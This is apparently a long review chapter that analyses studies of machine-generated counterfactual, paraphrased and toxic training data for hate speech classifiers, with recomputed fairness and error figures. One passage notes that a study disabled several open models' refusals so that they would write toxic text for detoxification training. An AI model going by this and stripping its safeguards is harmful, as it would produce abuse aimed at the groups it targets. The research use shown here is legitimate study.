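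*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about training data and reported a large gap between human and model edits. The models it tested wrote fluent edits but changed too much, and their edits left the label unchanged more often for hate speech than for sentiment. The models were also poor at checking edits because they tended to confirm whatever label the prompt supplied. GPT-4 did this less but rated its own edits more favorably, possibly because its safety training had kept them free of harmful content. A builder who uses a model to check edits should therefore have it label each one without seeing the intended label, and preferably use a different model from the one that wrote them.

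### Identity swaps in Dutch

A model making an identity swap doesn't have to add or remove hate, but it must still repeat any hate in the original. Builders usually make swaps with word lists or templates. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) objected that these methods ignore grammar and context and miss subtle references to a group. They proposed using language models instead.

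Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared two language-model prompts with two substitution methods on 2,649 Dutch posts that contained at least one of 85 terms for social groups. One prompt let the model choose the new group, and the other restricted it to the 85 terms. A dictionary method replaced each term with others of the same category and part of speech. A likelihood method tried every term and kept the swaps that were at least as probable under GPT-2 as the original. For example, if a post demands that all Moroccans go back to their country, the likelihood method should accept "Turks" more readily than "Germans", because people in the Netherlands more often say such things about Turks.

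All four methods made mistakes. The dictionary changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina", and the likelihood method produced "coming out as young". The model with the list changed "black" to "white" in a Dutch idiom that literally means "making somebody black" but refers to discrediting them. The model with a free choice wrote the most natural swaps but once replaced a football club's colours with words about education.

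Bauer and colleagues then further trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on each set of swaps. They measured its fairness by counterfactual token fairness (CTF), which is based on the difference between a classifier's outputs for a text x and its swapped copy x′:

CTF = average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is 1 if the classifier labels the text toxic and 0 if it doesn't. The paper's formula adds up the differences, but its results look like averages. Suppose a classifier labels "hug Germans", "hug Belgians" and "hug women" harmless but "hug Turks" toxic. If "hug Germans" is the original, the three differences are 0, 0 and 1, so the CTF, taken as an average, is 0.33. A CTF of 0 means swapping the group never changes the label.

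The researchers put each of the 85 terms into 17 toxic phrases, such as "destroy [group]", and 17 harmless ones, such as "hug [group]". The table's last column gives a separate measure, the demographic parity difference, which compares how often the classifier flags texts about each category of group. Lower values are fairer in every column except the first.

| Source of swaps | Number of swaps | CTF, toxic phrases | CTF, harmless phrases | CTF, average | Parity difference |
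|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Language model, from the list | 21,562 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Dictionary | 20,393 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood | 49,104 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All four sets of swaps that Bauer and colleagues tested improved the average result but worsened the results on toxic phrases. These figures don't support their conclusion that the swaps from the two simpler methods improved fairness and that the language model's swaps did not, particularly for toxic texts. The language model with a free choice did slightly better than the dictionary on toxic phrases and on average. The likelihood method did best overall, but it supplied more than twice as many swaps as any other method.

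The paper also reports an F1 of 0.79 with the simpler methods and 0.61 with the language model's swaps. It suggests that the language model's swaps added noise, but the gap probably comes from averaging the scores in two different ways. Averaging the paper's F1 scores for the four types of post gives between 0.61 and 0.63 for every classifier, including the one trained without swaps.

Training on swaps may have worsened the results on toxic phrases by making the classifiers more reluctant to flag anything. After this training, they caught only 80% or 81% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and correctly recognised more of the acceptable ones. Such reluctance would increase the differences between groups on toxic phrases and reduce them on harmless ones. For example, a classifier that flags "destroy [group]" for 94 groups in 100 has a CTF of about 0.11 on that phrase, while one that flags it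 for 80 has a CTF of about 0.32. A classifier that never flags anything has a perfect CTF of 0, so the measure is only useful alongside error rates.

### Finding shortcuts with UNMASK

CTF tests only groups that somebody has listed. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) present a system that looks for shortcuts without such a list. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

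First, a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short computer rule that is true or false for any text, such as whether the text contains "idiot" or "stupid". On CivilComments, the model proposed 1,695 patterns, and 223 remained after the system removed faulty and duplicate rules. The system then looked for patterns that correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and kept the ten best.

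A pattern can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier using it. UNMASK therefore has GPT-4o edit texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A rule checks that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK then measures how much the edits lower the classifier's probability for the label correlated with the pattern. On inference data, RoBERTa did not use three of the patterns that BERT used, and neither model used the pattern with the strongest correlation.

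Both toxicity classifiers depended on all ten patterns. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's predicted probability of "toxic" by an average of 49 percentage points, and removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered it by 46. When a text contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so these figures overstate the effect of each one.

The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". Calling these words a shortcut is questionable, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. Removing it may make the comment harmless, in which case the classifier should lower its score. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, but the error rate for this one pattern could still be high. When UNMASK shows that a classifier depends on a word, a person still has to decide whether that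 dependence is a mistake.

To weaken the shortcuts, the researchers retrained only the classifier's last layer, on data in which each pattern appeared equally often under both labels. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for toxic or harmless comments about any of eight identity groups, rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% with BERT. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

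Another way of using the same patterns showed the familiar trade-off between false alarms and misses. For all eight groups, it was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones than a version based on single-word statistics.

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit a rule. It recovered six of the eight identity groups on its own but missed "male" and "female". It would also have trouble detecting shortcuts based on style or tone, which are the kind that ChatGPT's polite rewrites are most likely to create.

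### What accuracy on pairs adds

Edited pairs can also serve as test data, with a classifier scored on the share of pairs in which it labels both texts correctly. Wang and Song found that this score can mostly be predicted from the classifier's accuracy on single texts. On Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, the model DeepSeek Flash labeled 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edits correctly. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get 0.955 × 0.920 = 87.9% of the pairs right, and it actually got 87.7%. For all four models they tested, on both the reviews and HateCheck, the predicted and actual shares differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

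This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a and b are the accuracies on the two texts of a pair and φ is the correlation between being right about one and being right about the other, then

accuracy on pairs = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If a classifier is 99% accurate on each text, even a strong correlation of 0.55 raises its accuracy on pairs only from 98.0% to 98.6%. If it is 70% accurate, the same correlation raises its accuracy on pairs from 49% to 61%. The finding therefore applies to accurate classifiers, and accuracy on pairs could still be informative for weak ones. The same arithmetic applies to chatbot filters that developers test on paired requests.

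The correlation itself is more useful because a high value means the classifier fails on both texts for a common reason. It was close to zero on the film reviews but reached 0.55 for the model Hy4 Preview on HateCheck pairs that should have the same label. Many of these pairs are a statement and a misspelled version of it. When Hy4 missed a hateful statement about women, it often missed the misspelled version too.

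Comparing labels group by group also reveals errors that overall accuracy does not show. Changing only the group altered Hy4's label on 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, although both models had a balanced accuracy above 95%. Hy4 missed hate against women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it gave reasons that described the attack as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but it described the same attack on another group as hate speech. The reasons a model gives may not describe how it reached its label.

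Hy4 missed attacks on immigrants more often than the same statements about other groups, and adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt widened this gap from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's stated reasons for labelling attacks on immigrants as harmless included this omission.

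## Paraphrased hate speech and what the paraphrase loses

A paraphrase should mean the same as its original, so a developer who paraphrases a labelled collection can copy the old labels and get new training text without paying annotators. Paraphrasing is also an easier request for a cautious model than adding hate to a harmless text, because the hate is already there. *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on about 30,000 social media posts. Classifiers trained on the paraphrases did slightly worse on posts from the same source and much better on other data, even though the paraphrasing models had softened much of the hate, which made many of the copied labels wrong. Some of the improvement probably came from the classifiers flagging more posts of every kind.

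### The posts and the paraphrases

The originals came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 35,242 English posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. Its annotators had judged whether each post was hateful and whether it concerned race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality, age or disability. Casula and colleagues averaged the hatefulness judgments, which labeled 26% of the posts hateful, and used 30,132 posts for training.

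Three open models paraphrased every training post: Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7 billion parameters, and two models from the French company Mistral AI, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral. The prompt was "Paraphrase this text", followed by the post. The researchers discarded badly formatted outputs and near copies of the original.

Half of the experiments also used label filtering, a common step in work with synthetic data that discards any synthetic text an existing classifier labels differently than intended. Here, the classifier was trained on the original posts.

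They then trained RoBERTa on the paraphrases, with and without the originals, and averaged five runs. The in-domain test used 3,524 held-out posts from the same corpus. The out-of-domain tests were HateCheck and 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US elections. Those tweets are labelled for offensive language, a wider category than hate speech. The table gives macro-F1.

| Training data | Texts | Hateful share | In-domain | Tweets | HateCheck |
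|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 30,132 | 26% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2, unfiltered | 28,289 | 26% | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Mistral, unfiltered | 29,344 | 26% | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral, unfiltered | 29,351 | 26% | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Llama 2, filtered | 20,187 | 2% | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.346 |
| Mistral, filtered | 22,483 | 4% | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.371 |
| Mixtral, filtered | 22,370 | 3% | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |

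Without label filtering, the paraphrases lowered in-domain scores by four to six points but raised scores by 17 to 18 points on the tweets and 22 to 28 on HateCheck. With filtering, the in-domain loss almost disappeared, but so did most of the gain on the tweets, and the HateCheck scores fell slightly below the score obtained with the original posts. Two smaller classifiers showed much the same pattern, with larger in-domain losses and, in some cases, small gains remaining after filtering.

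Training on originals and unfiltered paraphrases together was a compromise. In-domain scores stayed at 0.81, while scores rose to 0.58–0.59 on the tweets and 0.56–0.62 on HateCheck. This is the more attractive option for a builder who has the original posts and may use them, because it doesn't lower in-domain scores.

### What label filtering removed

Each model produced roughly 7,500 paraphrases of hateful posts. The filter kept only about 400 to 900 of them per model but nearly all the paraphrases of harmless posts, as the class shares in the table show.

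The filter correctly discarded some texts because the paraphrase had removed the hate. Others were probably still hateful, but in politer words. The filter was trained on posts full of slurs and swearing, and Casula and colleagues suggest that it misjudged texts whose style differed too much from those posts. The original data lack politely worded hate, so a filter trained on them will tend to discard the most useful examples along with the mislabelled ones.

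Training on the filtered sets also makes the new classifier more like the old one. The sets contain only texts for which the old classifier's prediction matched the recorded label, so a classifier trained on them has little chance to learn anything the old one had not already learned. That would explain why the two have similar scores on all three tests.

### What the annotators found

Two annotators with expertise in hate speech and machine-written text checked 3,500 texts. For the first 500, three quarters of which were paraphrases, they judged whether a person or a model had written each one, and they were right 88% of the time. The model-written texts were often recognizable by their odd politeness. For example, a crude demand to stop some "queer feminist" nonsense became a request to "kindly halt this conduct".

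The other 3,000 texts were paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, and half were of hateful originals. Grammar was rarely a problem, but Llama 2 failed to paraphrase 14% of its texts, Mistral 11% and Mixtral 5%. In these cases the model either refused or described the post instead of rewriting it. These replies kept the original post's label in the training data.

Almost half of the 3,000 texts no longer had the label of their originals, and most of these changes were from hateful to harmless. All three models softened the posts. The two Mistral models did so slightly less than Llama 2, which, unlike them, officially has safeguards against toxic output. Other texts changed from harmless to hateful, often because the paraphrase lost the sarcasm. One post mocked the idea that brown people are "barbaric" for defending their home, and its paraphrase called them savage in earnest.

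The annotators did not relabel the originals, so some of the apparent changes are disagreements with the corpus's own annotators. The training data should also have a lower share of wrong labels than the sample, because only 26% of the training posts were hateful. Suppose that 47 of every 100 sampled texts had changed, 40 of them from hateful to harmless. Then 80% of the training texts labelled hateful would be harmless and 14% of those labelled harmless would be hateful, so about 31% of the training labels would be wrong.

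More than a third of the paraphrases also dropped any reference to the group the original post was about, and references to gender, race and sexuality were lost most often. When a post was about several kinds of group at once, such as black women, over half of the paraphrases mentioned only one kind or none. Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training focuses on the most common targets of hate and so affects texts about them most.

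To see which words a classifier might learn from, the researchers ranked the words most strongly associated with the "hateful" label, separately for posts about each kind of group. These are some of the top ten in the original posts and in Mixtral's paraphrases:

| Posts about | Original posts | Mixtral's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | slurs for women, swear words | woman, women, person, promiscuous, foolish |
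| Sexuality | slurs for gay people, swear words, gay | homosexual, gay, person, behavior, effeminate |
| Race | racial slurs, swear words, white | individuals, people, white, black, African |
| Disability | slurs for disabled people, swear words, kill | individuals, impaired, intelligence, ignorant |

Ordinary names for groups had replaced the slurs in the lists. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat "woman" or "homosexual" as a sign of hate, which is the shortcut that this kind of training data should weaken.

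Llama 2's lists also include "respectful", "offensive" and "derogatory", which probably come from its refusals and descriptions rather than from paraphrases. These words carry the same risk as ChatGPT's refusals in the 2023 comparison of edits.

### How mislabelled texts could help

One explanation is that the paraphrases stopped a different shortcut from working. Researchers often gather hate speech by searching for keywords, and a classifier trained on the result can do well in-domain by relying on slurs. Such a classifier misses the hateful cases in HateCheck, which mostly use neutral names for groups, as in "I hate women". Some of the paraphrases express contempt without a slur, so a classifier trained on them has to detect the contempt itself. Casula and colleagues similarly suggest that paraphrasing varied the wording and replaced the familiar shortcuts with less predictable ones.

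The other explanation is the trade-off already seen with human edits. If many harmless texts about women are labeled "hateful", a classifier will flag any text about women more readily.

The paper reports no false positive rates, but the in-domain ones follow from its other figures. If a share h of the test posts is hateful, and a classifier catches a share r of the hateful posts and flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

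F1 for hate = 2hr / (hr + (1 − h)f + h)

F1 for harmless posts has a matching formula, and its value on the in-domain test can be calculated from the macro-F1 and F1 for hate that the paper gives. Since h is about 0.26 on that test, this leaves two equations with two unknowns. The results are approximate because the published scores are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
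|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 71% | 9% |
| Llama 2, unfiltered | 81% | 20% |
| Mistral, unfiltered | 83% | 21% |
| Mixtral, unfiltered | 86% | 24% |
| Mixtral, filtered | 71% | 10% |
| Originals and unfiltered Mixtral | 75% | 11% |

On in-domain data, training on the unfiltered paraphrases made the classifier much more likely to flag posts. For every 1,000 posts on a platform where 5% are hateful, a classifier trained on Mixtral's paraphrases instead of the originals would catch about seven more hateful posts and wrongly flag about 140 more harmless ones.

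The same calculation is impossible for the two outside tests, because the paper gives only macro-F1 for them. A partial check is to compare those scores with what a classifier would get by ignoring the text. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so a classifier that calls every case hateful has an F1 of 0.82 for hateful cases and zero for harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. One that never flags anything scores 0.24. One that flags cases at random scores at most about 0.50, which it reaches by flagging about 70% of them.

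By this standard, the classifier trained on original posts did very badly on HateCheck. It scored 0.386, lower than always answering "hateful" would, most likely because it flagged very little. The classifiers trained with Mistral's and Mixtral's paraphrases reached 0.665, well above what constant or random answers could achieve, so they could tell hateful cases from harmless ones to some extent.

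That does not prove that they could do so better than the original classifier, which might have scored much higher with a lower threshold. A score of 0.67 also doesn't show how many harmless cases a classifier flags. On HateCheck, a classifier that catches 70% of the hateful cases and flags 32% of the harmless ones scores 0.67, and so does one that catches 90% and flags 59%. The results on the tweets are no more conclusive, because a classifier trained on hate speech will miss many posts that are merely offensive, and one that flags posts more readily will score higher for catching them.

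The results from the combined training set are the best evidence for a real improvement. The classifier trained on it flagged only slightly more harmless in-domain posts than the original classifier did, yet its HateCheck score rose from 0.39 to 0.62. If it had simply become more likely to flag any post, it would also have flagged many more of the harmless in-domain ones. Still, it may have learned to flag tidy sentences about a group, like those in HateCheck, more readily while judging rough posts as before. The gain was only about nine points on the tweets, which are closer in style to the original posts. Comparing the classifiers at equal false positive rates would settle whether the improvement is real.

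### Rewriting as a replacement for real posts

Paraphrases can be useful even if they don't make a classifier more accurate, because the original posts are hard to keep and share. Hateful posts disappear from platforms, terms of use restrict sharing them, and anyone can trace an anonymised post to its writer by typing it into a search engine. In the doctoral thesis *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, Casula (2024) asks whether paraphrases could replace the originals altogether.

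The source posts were 2,161 of the tweets from the offensive-language collection and 3,013 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Llama 2 rewrote each post at least nine times, using three different prompts. One version of the experiment asked for paraphrases, and the other asked for more informal wording to counter the model's tendency to write politely. After label filtering, one of the remaining rewrites, chosen at random, replaced the original post. Posts with no remaining rewrites were dropped.

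In-domain, the classifiers trained on rewrites matched those trained on originals to within half a point of macro-F1. Out-of-domain results were mixed. Rewriting the Measuring Hate Speech posts raised the score on the tweets from 0.54 to between 0.61 and 0.63 and the score on HateCheck from 0.34 to between 0.35 and 0.36. Rewriting the tweets raised the score on Measuring Hate Speech by about two points, but lowered the HateCheck score from 0.52 to 0.51 with paraphrases and to 0.47 with informal rewrites.

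Asking several times seems to have let a larger share of the hateful posts pass the filter. If a quarter of the 3,013 posts were hateful, as in the whole corpus, the number left after filtering implies that at least 25% of the hateful posts passed as paraphrases and at least 45% as informal rewrites. In the larger study, which asked Llama 2 only once per post, the figure was about 5%.

The thesis also gives the F1 for abusive texts on every test, so we can estimate error rates on the outside tests. If 31% of the test tweets were offensive, as in the whole collection, the classifier trained on original Measuring Hate Speech posts caught about 16% of the offensive tweets and flagged about 4% of the others. With paraphrases, it caught about 30% and flagged about 6%. The extra detections look worth the extra false flags, though the classifier still missed about 70% of the offensive tweets. On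 HateCheck, by the same method, the share of hateful cases caught rose only from 12% to 14%, and the share of harmless cases flagged rose by the same amount.

Some slurs were still among the words most typical of abuse in the rewritten posts, unlike in the larger study. This may be because the filter had nine or more versions to choose from and would have favoured those that kept a word it recognised.

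The privacy results were encouraging. An annotator searched for the sources of 200 rewritten tweets. About half of the originals were still online, and searching for the original text found 60% of those, while searching for the rewritten text found none. The annotator searched manually with an ordinary search engine, so a more determined search might still succeed, for instance by someone who has a copy of the original collection and compares meanings.

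### Repeating and scrambling real posts

If part of the benefit comes from something other than the content of the synthetic text, a simpler method might provide it too. In an earlier paper, *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2023) compared synthetic text with oversampling, which means repeating some of the real examples during training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 or 2,000 labelled posts from each of four collections, then added 2,000 of its texts after label filtering. They tried four ways of telling GPT-2 which label to write for.

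With RoBERTa and 500 posts, oversampling matched or beat the best of the four kinds of generated text in 11 of the 16 combinations of training and test collection. With 2,000 posts, neither method helped much. Casula and Tonelli advised against generating training text for this task, given the resources it requires and its erratic results, though they generated the text with GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

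Their HateCheck results show readier flagging directly, because they give the accuracy for each type of case. These are the figures for classifiers that started from 500 posts in one Twitter collection:

| Added texts | Direct threats | Denials such as "I would never hurt any woman" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 76% |
| Repeated originals | 73% | 34% |
| GPT-2 texts, four methods | 50% to 71% | 42% to 63% |

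Both methods caught many more threats but also misjudged many more harmless denials. The method that caught the most threats also misjudged the most denials. The pattern was weaker for some other collections, but classifiers starting from 500 posts generally got better at catching hateful uses of slurs and worse at recognising harmless ones. The words most typical of offensive posts also changed, and "girl", "gay" and "jews" became more important in some generated sets.

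A second method that takes little compute is Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which alters the real posts by replacing words with synonyms, or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, added about 30,000 texts to 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using either EDA or one of four small open models. Half of the 16 generation methods specified which kind of group the model should write about, and all of them used label filtering.

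EDA raised macro-F1 from 0.773 to 0.799, and the best generated set raised it to 0.798. Annotators read 70 texts from that generated set and found all of them nonsensical, so the classifier can't have improved by learning more from them about how people express hate. Casula and Tonelli suggest that small disturbances make a classifier more robust. Repeating the 1,000 posts left macro-F1 at 0.773, so in this experiment the gain depended on some variation in the text but not on the text making sense.

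### Uneven effects across groups

The table gives the same study's F1 scores for hateful posts about each kind of group, showing which groups benefit. The researchers generated texts with Google's T5, which they had further trained on the 1,000 posts, and specified which group it should write about. The last column gives results for 15,000 scrambled posts combined with a similar number of generated ones.

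| Group | No added texts | EDA | Generated | EDA and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.687 | 0.667 | 0.695 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.771 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.596 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.601 | 0.566 | 0.628 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.808 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.588 |

Every group gained, but religion gained 14 points from the combination and age only four. Casula and Tonelli think how broad a category is matters more than how rare it is, because "origin" covers hostility to people from any country and each religion attracts its own kind of abuse. Rarity in the training data does not explain the differences, since posts about disability are scarce, yet the classifier handled them fairly well from the start. The combination beat EDA by only a point or so for most groups,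 a small gain for the computing needed to generate and filter 100,000 texts.

*On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) added a stronger generator, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The best set made with Llama gave a macro-F1 of 0.801, slightly above EDA's 0.799, but a lower F1 for hate, 0.701 against 0.714. EDA was still better than generated text alone for every group except age.

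The gap was wider on HateCheck. Without added texts, F1 for hate ranged from 0.10 for cases about trans people to 0.25 for cases about gay people. With EDA, it ranged from 0.40 for women to 0.64 for black people, while no generated set exceeded 0.46 for any group. The researchers describe the scores with EDA as more even. The ratio of the best group's score to the worst group's did fall, from 2.5 to about 1.6, but the difference between them grew from 15 points to 24.

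Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably produce texts about that group. In the annotators' samples, the share of generated texts that concerned the requested kind of group ranged from 36% with one of the older models to 72% with Llama 3.1. When the researchers requested hate about age, one of the resulting texts insulted white men. A dataset builder who requests equal numbers of texts for seven kinds of group may therefore get quite different proportions, and label filtering won't catch the error because it checks only whether a text is hateful.

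## The narrow vocabulary of machine-written insults

Models that paraphrase hateful posts tend to drop the slurs. Researchers can disable a model's refusals and get it to write abuse, but the abuse may still be repetitive. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had such models write toxic versions of neutral texts, then trained another model on the results to turn toxic text neutral. This worked less well than training the same model on real toxic posts, which they attribute to the generators' small stock of insults. Their figures only partly support that explanation. Other studies do find machine-written text repetitive, and one finds that adding more of it soon stops helping.

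### Toxic versions of neutral texts

The human data came from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), which took toxic sentences from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's comment collections and paid crowd workers to write neutral versions. For example, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" became "so why would anyone believe this person?" Other workers checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and removed the offence. The collection has 11,939 pairs for training and 671 for testing.

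Pletenev and colleagues reversed the process. They disabled the refusals of five open models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and Cogito v1), gave them the neutral sentences, and asked for toxic versions with the same meaning. They also did this with negative film reviews, which brought the total to ten synthetic training sets. They trained BART, a language model often used for rewriting, on each set and on the human pairs, then tested every version on the real toxic sentences.

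Three automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, measure whether a rewrite is free of toxicity, how much of the original meaning it keeps, and how fluent it is. The joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the products, so a rewrite with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 contributes 0.49. The synthetic rows in this table are averages over the five generators.

| Toxic half of the training pairs | Free of toxicity | Meaning kept | Fluency | Joint score |
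|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
| Models' versions of the same texts | 0.840 | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.445 |
| Models' versions of film reviews | 0.849 | 0.509 | 0.789 | 0.341 |

Individual joint scores ranged from 0.428 to 0.459 for the same texts and from 0.322 to 0.362 for the film reviews, so every synthetic set did worse than the human data.

The study's "human evaluation" used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the rewrites from the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the model it was compared with. Judgments by people would have been useful, because Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the share of rewrites that people accepted on all three criteria. Two systems they tested had the same joint score, 0.62, but people accepted 37% of the rewrites from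 one and 15% from the other. A gap as small as the one between 0.459 and 0.481 may therefore mean little in practice.

### Does the vocabulary explain the gap?

Pletenev and colleagues counted 390 distinct insults in the human data and between 293 and 386 in the synthetic sets. A few words also made up much of the models' swearing. Qwen3-32B used one form of the f-word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The paper does not give the number of texts behind these totals, so shares are easier to compare. The top word accounts for 56% of all uses of the five most common words in Qwen's text and 42% in the human data. The share is 41% for the smaller Llama model, so by this measure its swearing was no more concentrated on one word than people's.

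The number of distinct insults in a training set does not predict how well the set works. Qwen3-32B's versions of film reviews contain 386, almost as many as the human data, but gave a joint score of only 0.338. The larger Llama model's versions of the ParaDetox texts contain the fewest, 293, and gave 0.451. The paper reports a "clear correlation" between the insults in the training data and those that the rewriting model failed to remove from the test sentences. The human data did contain the most distinct insults and leave the fewest behind, 34. Among the ten synthetic sets, however, the correlation is only about 0.1, and sets with more insults left slightly more behind rather than fewer.

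The separate scores suggest another cause for the film reviews' weaker results. Models trained on film reviews scored lower on preserving meaning and on fluency than those trained on the other synthetic sets, but they removed toxicity about as well. A model that had seen too few insults should fail to remove them. Pletenev and colleagues note that adding abuse to an already negative review often distorts its meaning, and a model trained on such pairs learns to change the meaning too. Film reviews are also unlike the posts in the test.

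The comparison on the same texts is cleaner because only the toxic half of each pair differs. Most of the shortfall is in removing toxicity, as expected if the vocabulary is narrow or repetitive. Narrow vocabulary could therefore explain the smaller gap, from 0.481 to 0.445, but probably not the larger one. Training on synthetic sets with the same number of insults but a more even spread of words would test this directly.

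Machine-written text can be useful training data for this task. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) paired real toxic posts with neutral versions written by models. In German, Spanish and Russian, rewriting models trained on 400 of these pairs did better on average than models trained on 400 pairs with human rewrites. The results depend on which half of the pair the model wrote. A rewriting model takes the toxic half as input and learns to produce the neutral half, so training on synthetic toxic text prepares it poorly for real posts.

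Pletenev and colleagues didn't train a harm classifier, but one could have the same problem, since it also has to process real toxic posts. If one swear word appears in most of the toxic training texts, a classifier could learn to treat that word as a sign of toxicity. It might then flag friendly posts that contain the word and miss threats that don't.

### Measuring variety

A count of distinct words is hard to interpret without knowing how long the text is. The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words, so 2,000 distinct words in a text of 10,000 give a ratio of 0.2. Distinct-n does the same for sequences of n words, and *PersonaHate* (2026) uses it to check whether writing as invented characters makes hate speech more varied. Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with the others in the collection. The compression ratio, a file's original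 size divided by its compressed size, is higher for repetitive text.

Most of these measures also depend on length, since longer texts reuse more words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), whole news articles, averaging 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62. The first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.37 and so looked more varied, although the same journalists had written them. Self-BLEU depended little on length. The paper recommends reporting it with the compression ratio, the repetition of long phrases and the average length of the texts.

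Heaps' law describes how a vocabulary grows with the amount of text:

V = K × n^β

Here n is the total number of words, V is the number of different words, and K and β are constants fitted to the text. Doubling the text multiplies the vocabulary by 1.6 if β is 0.7, but by only 1.4 if β is 0.5.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared people's answers to general questions with answers from twelve language models. Vocabulary grew much faster in the human answers. Human answers scored 89 and machine answers 80 on a scale based on Self-BLEU, where 100 means no overlap. The machine answers were three times as long, but length probably doesn't explain the gap, because it is only weakly related to Self-BLEU. Models with over 400 billion parameters were not significantly more varied than models with about ten billion, so a larger generator may not solve the problem.

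Heaps' law also suggests that Qwen3-32B's vocabulary was even narrower than the insult counts indicate. Its five most common words appeared about 27,800 times, against 14,500 for the top five in the human data. If Qwen had been as varied as the human writers, it should have used more than 390 different insults in that much more swearing, but neither of its sets reached 390.

But a richer vocabulary does not guarantee a better classifier. In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024), five models paraphrased news, reviews and user commands from six data sets. Forbidding words typical of earlier paraphrases increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations of model and data set, but only by about 2% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Showing the models unusual earlier paraphrases as examples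 increased it in only nine. Yet the examples improved the trained classifiers more often than forbidding words did, with significant gains in 14 of 30 comparisons when the classifier was a Mistral model and in two when it was BERT. The examples apparently added something other than new words, such as different sentence structures.

### When more examples stop helping

If a generator repeats itself, each new batch of text should teach a classifier less than the one before. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 11 languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote training texts for three tasks: judging sentiment, identifying topics, and recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant. Each prompt included ten real examples. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, on between 10 and 400 texts, either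 synthetic or human-written, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

With up to about 100 texts, synthetic and human data worked equally well, though the paper's conclusion puts the limit nearer 50. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human data but levelled off with synthetic data. At 400 texts, human data led by up to ten percentage points in languages with few or moderate resources, such as Welsh and Swahili, and by up to five in English and German. Training on synthetic text also more often produced a classifier that did worse than chance.

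The early texts were still valuable. On average across the tasks, small models trained on as few as 50 synthetic texts outperformed the large model that wrote them, although the large model usually did better on sentiment.

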